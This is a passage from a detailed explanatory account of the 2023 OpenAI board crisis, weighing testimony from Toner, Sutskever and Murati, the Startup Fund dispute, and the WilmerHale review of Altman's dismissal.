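This also casts some doubt on how the Times explained the board's divisions. In the December reconstruction, Mickle and colleagues described a board of people with "competing AI philosophies", some worried about danger and others focused on benefits. The directors did differ in this way, and two people told the reporters that some directors thought ChatGPT's success was at odds with creating safe AI. But people who agree about AI can fight just as bitterly over who appoints the next directors. Sutskever, whom the Times presented as among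 the most fearful of AI, had been willing to see Toner leave.

### The alleged attempt to remove Altman in 2021

Metz and colleagues also compared Sutskever's frustration with an episode in 2021. Three people familiar with it told them that a senior AI scientist and other researchers had gone to the board to try to push Altman out. When this failed, the researchers left and founded Anthropic. The reporters did not name the scientist, but the description fits Dario Amodei.

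Anthropic gave the Times two statements. In the first, a spokeswoman, Sally Aldous, said that the founders had left OpenAI "on mutually agreeable terms" after "reasonably amicable negotiations". That could be true even if they had tried to remove Altman beforehand. In the second, the company denied that there had been any attempt to oust him "at the time the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI". This wording doesn't rule out an earlier attempt, but it may just be a natural way to answer a question about why they left.

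In his memo, Sutskever described Amodei's demand for Brockman's dismissal. This supports the part of the Times's story about a serious fight at the top of the company before Anthropic existed, but in Sutskever's account the target was Brockman. The Times's sources could have heard about that fight and misremembered its target. Equally, researchers who could not get a clear answer from Altman about Brockman might have turned against Altman too. Three anonymous sources and a carefully worded denial are not enough to settle the question, and the Times was right to print both.

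### Toner's explanation

Toner gave her first long public account in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The directors had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. She said that Altman always had an innocent explanation, but that after years of this the four who fired him "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". She also rejected the theory that a technical advance had frightened the directors.

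Toner said that after her paper came out, "Sam started lying to other board members" to push her out, at a time when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him". Hetzner introduced this part of the interview by writing that things "came to a head" after the paper, but Toner more modestly called the episode "another example" that damaged the directors' trust.

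Her testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, which the jury watched on video on 6 May 2026, was similar. Ortutay and O'Brien quote her as saying, "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,' so no one single cause." The pattern consisted of Altman's resistance to oversight and problems with his honesty and candor. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* has a longer version of her answer, in which she adds "his manipulation of board processes" and the concerns raised by two members of his inner management team, Sutskever and Mira Murati. The Verge (2026) reports that, in Toner's view, their concerns had materially advanced the board's own. The calls about McCauley would fit under manipulation of board processes. She did not list the paper among the reasons.

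Others supported parts of this. Shivon Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the "entire board" had been extremely concerned about the lack of communication before its release, according to Robertson and colleagues. Zilis was not a neutral witness, since she has children with Musk and his lawyers represented her at the trial, but her complaint matches one that Toner had made two years earlier. McCauley went further, testifying that employees were copying Altman's lying and that this had produced "a culture of deceit" (quoted in Lopatto 2026). Toner told the court that she had not been surprised to learn of ChatGPT from screenshots. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media* quotes her as saying, "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things."

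The December reconstruction reports a similar complaint. In September 2023, Altman met investors in the Middle East about a project to make AI chips, and three people familiar with the matter said the board worried that he was not sharing all his plans. Directors who already felt uninformed would have been quick to think the worst when they compared what they had heard about Toner.

Evidence beyond Toner's own account suggests that her paper did not cause Altman's dismissal. Sutskever, who cast the vote that made a majority, disliked the paper and for a while wanted Toner off the board, so if it influenced him at all, it turned him against her. He had also been considering Altman's removal since long before she published it. In December 2023, two people familiar with the directors' thinking said the Toner episode had not by itself spurred their decision, though it was one of several incidents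 that convinced them they could not trust Altman. This evidence matters because Toner has an obvious reason to play down the paper. If it had caused the dismissal, the vote would look like the revenge of a director who was about to lose her seat. Even by her own account, she had a personal stake in the decision because Altman was trying to remove her.

Altman's actions after the paper came out mattered more. Many of the directors' older complaints concerned things he had failed to tell them, which he could attribute to oversight or haste. This time they believed he had made a false statement about a colleague, which they could check by asking her. The calls probably also affected the timing, since the independent directors now knew he was trying to change the board, and they still had the votes to dismiss him.

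## Mira Murati's concerns and the WilmerHale review

Toner and Sutskever both had personal quarrels with Altman, which made their complaints easy to discount. In March 2024 the Times reported similar complaints from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the directors had picked to replace him.

### The article of 7 March 2024

Isaac, Mickle and Metz published their article a day before OpenAI announced the result of the law firm WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal. According to their unnamed sources, Murati approached some directors in October 2023 with concerns about Altman's leadership. She said he would first charm people into supporting his decisions by telling them what they wanted to hear, then try to undermine their credibility if they resisted or took too long to decide. She told the directors she had already sent Altman a private memo about some of his behavior, and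 she shared details from it.

Sutskever made similar complaints that month, and some directors feared that he and Murati would leave if nobody dealt with Altman's behavior, and that other staff would follow. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *An OA update*, took this to mean that Murati had threatened to quit, but the Times article reports only the directors' fear.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the main passages of the Times article in *OpenAI: The Board Expands*, noted that it mentions neither AI safety nor Toner, and that neither executive describes a specific incident. Without one, readers could not tell whether Murati was accusing Altman of deceit or of being a difficult boss.

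Mowshowitz doubted that the directors dismissed Altman mainly to keep Murati and Sutskever, because dismissing him risked losing many more people, starting with Brockman. He was right about the risk, but WilmerHale found that the directors expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee the upheaval. They could therefore have had this motive and misjudged how the staff would react.

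The Washington Post had reported much of this in December 2023 without naming Murati. Two people with knowledge of the situation told the Post that several senior employees' complaints of "psychological abuse" were a key factor in the board's decision, according to The Daily Beast's *Senior OpenAI Leaders Claimed Sam Altman Was ‘Psychologically Abusive’ Before Ouster*. Windows Central's *An ex-OpenAI board member says reports of psychological abuse* (2024) attributes the phrase to two executives. They were probably Murati and Sutskever, whose concerns Toner later singled out at the trial. If so, the Times's most important addition was Murati's name.

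Gwern inferred by elimination that D'Angelo or the former directors had talked to the Times. Murati also blamed the previous board. Former directors would have had a reason to publicize her role before OpenAI gave its own account, since complaints from Altman's deputy made the dismissal look less like a boardroom feud.

The Times had a conflict of interest too. In December 2023 it sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, which the March article disclosed. The Times's 2023 articles on the crisis predate the suit. Mowshowitz suspected the paper of making a company it was suing look as bad as it could while keeping each statement technically true. He still concluded that the article and Murati's reply could both be accurate.

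### Murati's reply

Murati wrote to OpenAI's staff the same night, and Isaac (2024) posted her note on X. She found it frustrating that "some people seem to want to cause chaos" while the company was trying to move on. She wrote that she and Altman had "a strong and productive partnership" and that she had not been shy about giving him feedback directly. "I never reached out to the board to give feedback about Sam", she wrote, but she said she gave feedback when individual directors asked for it, and that Altman had already heard all of it. She denied that this made her responsible for the old board's actions or meant she had supported them. She said she still found those actions "perplexing", had fought them "aggressively", and had worked with her colleagues to bring Altman back. She looked forward to the end of the review and the gossip.

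After the review, Murati published the note on X. She added that governance was critical to an institution's stability and that she was happy everyone could now move forward united. She also wrote that it had been disheartening to see the previous board try to "scapegoat" her with "anonymous and misleading claims" to save face.

Murati denied that she had started the conversations with directors, supported Altman's dismissal or been responsible for it. She did not deny criticizing Altman to directors or dispute the description of his methods. Her remark that Altman already knew her feedback is consistent with the report of a private memo. Some journalists overstated her denial. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024), extended it to any involvement in the firing, and Fortune (2024) wrote that she denied having complained to the board. Gwern more accurately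 wrote that her note largely confirmed the article.

Accounts differ on whether Murati approached the board or the directors approached her. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, published a detailed account of the dismissal in 2025, in an excerpt from her book on OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI #12*, Murati came to the board with a long list of complaints, and Altman responded by bringing the head of human resources to his one-to-one meetings with her until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. If she gave that assurance, she had a reason to insist later that the directors had come to her, but she may also have been right. Toner testified that the discussions about Altman began when Sutskever reached out, and directors who had heard his complaints would naturally have gone to Murati next.

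### The evidence she supplied

The March article mentioned no incidents, but Murati had documented several. Hagey traced the screenshots in Sutskever's memo largely to her account on Slack, the company's messaging system. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, adds that she passed Sutskever allegations about Altman's time at Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run. Sutskever was a director, so her statement that she answered individual directors' requests might just cover this, though "feedback" understates what she gave him.

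Hagey also offered a reason for the board's damaging silence in November 2023. She wrote, in a passage quoted by the blogger Reece (2025), that the directors felt they could not reveal that Murati had supplied "some of the most detailed evidence of Altman's management failings". They had counted on her to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent chief executive. The December reconstruction had reported that a lawyer advised them to say little, and they may have had both reasons. Mowshowitz objected that wanting to protect Murati does not explain why the directors failed to tell her why they were firing Altman.

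A trial exhibit dated 30 September 2022 may be the private memo that the Times reported. It lists complaints about Altman's management, and Murati apparently shared it with him. According to Field, she wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people caused "chaos and churn", and that OpenAI talked about focus while trying to do everything fast. Altman told her both that a team was failing and that he did not know what was going on. She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly, because hearing them from others undermined the company's leaders. She also objected to the company's main goal, $100 million in revenue, and to Altman's view that it "didn't matter how we got to this number".

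These passages support the Times's claim that Murati had criticized Altman to his face, and they predate both the crisis and her later rivalry with OpenAI. They describe a disorganized and impatient manager. Her deposition for *Musk v. Altman* better supports the harsher charge that he charmed people and then undermined them. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she agreed with descriptions of Altman as undermining her and pitting executives against each other.

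Murati also testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered, "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that Kwon's account did not match Altman's. She had the model reviewed anyway as a precaution.

This is almost certainly the GPT-4 Turbo episode in Sutskever's memo. Murati's testimony fills a gap in his, since he did not know whether a review had taken place. Her account conflicts with Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey, which implies that the model skipped the review. Murati was there and spoke under oath, so her version deserves more weight. But she did not hear what Kwon told Altman, who may have misunderstood him.

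Even with this episode in mind, Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related". She said she had wanted him to lead with clarity and "not undermine my ability to do my job". This is much milder than "psychological abuse", though she had reasons to be harsher by then, because she had left OpenAI in September 2024 and founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. When she left, Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024) mentioned the Times's earlier report of her "pivotal role".

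### Murati's texts during the crisis

The trial exhibits also include texts that Murati and Altman exchanged while the directors looked for someone to run the company. Field counted 78 over 14 hours, from early Sunday evening to Monday morning. At one point Altman asked whether things were going "directionally good or bad". "Directionally very bad," Murati replied. "Sam this is very bad." Fortune (2026) reported that the exchange inspired many memes during the trial.

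Murati told Altman that the directors did not want him in their meeting and had explained to her "why you can't be ceo". They wanted a new chief executive that night, Emmett Shear, whom she called "rando twitch guy". Field says this exchange began at about 2:30 on Monday morning. In the Times's chronology, the directors had named Shear by then, so the timestamps may come from a time zone east of California.

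Murati was on Altman's side by then. She hoped Nadella could "help undo this", and she told Altman the directors "don't care if everyone quits" as long as he did not have his "hand on agi". She was the first to sign the employees' letter. Early on Monday she texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". Later that morning she asked Nadella for a public statement of support for the team, so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", who ran the rival laboratories Google DeepMind and xAI.

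These messages support her claim that she fought the board's actions. They also make it harder to accept her March 2024 description of those actions as "perplexing", because by her own account during the crisis, the directors had walked her through "all the reasons". She may have meant that she found the reasons inadequate.

Toner gave a less flattering account. She testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" after the dismissal and did not want to remain interim chief unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. She said Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with directors had been a significant factor in the dismissal. Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realize "that she was the wind". The directors had kept quiet about Murati's part, and Toner apparently expected her to reveal it herself,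 even though her colleagues were in open revolt.

In her deposition, Murati criticized the board's decision and said OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* gives this as her reason for backing Altman's return. Sutskever gave much the same reason for changing sides. Murati's support for Altman's return is consistent with her complaints, since she could think him a poor manager and still believe the company would not survive without him.

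### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The March article named another source of distrust, the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund set up in late 2021 to invest in AI companies. It has OpenAI's name, but Altman legally owned it, and some directors thought this let the fund escape the nonprofit's oversight. According to The Decoder, OpenAI answered that the structure was temporary and had allowed the fund to start quickly.

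According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Hagey wrote that the fund held $175 million and that the directors were surprised to learn Altman owned it. OpenAI's investors would not share in the fund's profits. Altman said he did not benefit from it either. That may well be true, because a person can own a fund on paper without being entitled to its gains.

Toner said in 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, even though he constantly presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The temporary structure was more than two years old when the Times described it. Even if Altman never made money from the fund, the directors had good reason to think he should have told them he owned it.

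### The WilmerHale review

The deal that brought Altman back included an independent investigation. When Altman returned, he and Taylor told OpenAI's staff about it in messages, and Altman wrote that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would oversee it. On 8 December 2023 Taylor announced that the committee overseeing it consisted of himself and Summers. D'Angelo, the only remaining director who had voted to dismiss Altman, was not on it. After interviewing several law firms, Taylor and Summers chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale.

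Isaac and Metz reported on 28 February 2024 that the inquiry was nearing its end. On 7 March, Isaac wrote on X that OpenAI would finish the inquiry and name a new board "in the coming days". The company did both the next day.

OpenAI's announcement summarizes the findings. WilmerHale reviewed the events around the removal of Altman and Brockman. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. They considered the management and governance issues that people had brought to the old board, and others that the lawyers identified themselves.

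Gwern called the inquiry a whitewash, arguing that it was too narrow, that searching company messages quickly produces 30,000 documents, and that dozens of interviews would barely cover the main participants. The summary describes a somewhat wider scope than he acknowledged. One interviewee raised a more serious problem, telling The Washington Post that WilmerHale offered no confidential way to share information. Altman was running the company again by then, so employees with damaging things to say about him had an obvious reason to keep quiet. OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline only when the review was over.

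WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between Altman and the board. It found that the board's public statement of 17 November accurately gave its reasons. It said the directors had acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders, or making a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond to their concerns. It concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion" in dismissing him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

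The last finding means that the directors were not obliged to dismiss Altman, not that they were wrong to do so. The same sentence confirms that they were entitled to. A board can lawfully dismiss a chief executive for conduct far less serious than any that would require dismissal. The summary does not address whether Altman had been candid. It states that the board's statement reflected the board's reasons, which would be true even if the directors had misjudged him.

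Many readers will have come away thinking that the review cleared Altman more fully than it did. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) is far more favorable than the article's first sentence, which says that the inquiry cleared him of wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired". The Washington Post, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that according to OpenAI the firm found no problems with product safety, finances or statements to investors. According to the summary, WilmerHale found only that the board's decision "did not arise out of concerns" about those subjects. That finding is about the directors' motives, and OpenAI could have had safety problems that played no part in the vote.

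The finding on motives counts against the Times's first explanation of the dismissal, because it also rules out concern about "the pace of development". OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion, but Sutskever's and Toner's testimony supports it. Safety and trust are harder to separate than the summary suggests, however. If Altman misreported what a lawyer had said about a safety review, the directors could treat it as a question of honesty and still care partly because it involved safety.

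### The new board

Altman regained the board seat he gave up in November. Three new directors also joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo stayed. OpenAI also said it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. Mowshowitz complained that none of the new directors had known expertise in AI or its dangers, so nobody on the board could easily check Altman's technical claims.

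Taylor told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. Altman apologized for his handling of a former director, almost certainly Toner, who he had believed was harming OpenAI, and wrote that he should have acted "with more grace and care". Toner and McCauley responded in a joint statement that they had told the investigators "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". They wished the new board success but did not endorse the review's conclusions.

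### The missing report

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that WilmerHale had produced no written report. Farrow said in an interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, that they had confirmed the findings were "kept to oral briefings". He contrasted this with WilmerHale's investigations of the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, which ran to hundreds of published pages. Some coverage two years earlier, in March 2024, had assumed that a written report existed. OODA Loop (2024) wrote that the lawyers had "submitted their report" and that OpenAI had chosen not to publish it.

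OpenAI's announcement is consistent with this. It says that WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times" and does not mention a written report. The company may have had a legal reason to write little down, since the Securities and Exchange Commission was then examining whether it had misled investors. Outsiders have only OpenAI's summary, so they cannot check which incidents the lawyers examined or whom they believed.

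It is also unclear how much OpenAI's directors learned. Altman told The New Yorker he believed that everyone who joined the board after his reinstatement had received the oral briefings. "That's an absolute, outright lie," said a person with direct knowledge of the situation, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Altman stated only a belief, so he could have been mistaken without lying, and his accuser is anonymous. The announcement mentions briefings only for the committee, Taylor and Summers. Some directors told the magazine that continuing doubts about the review could create what one called "a need for another investigation".
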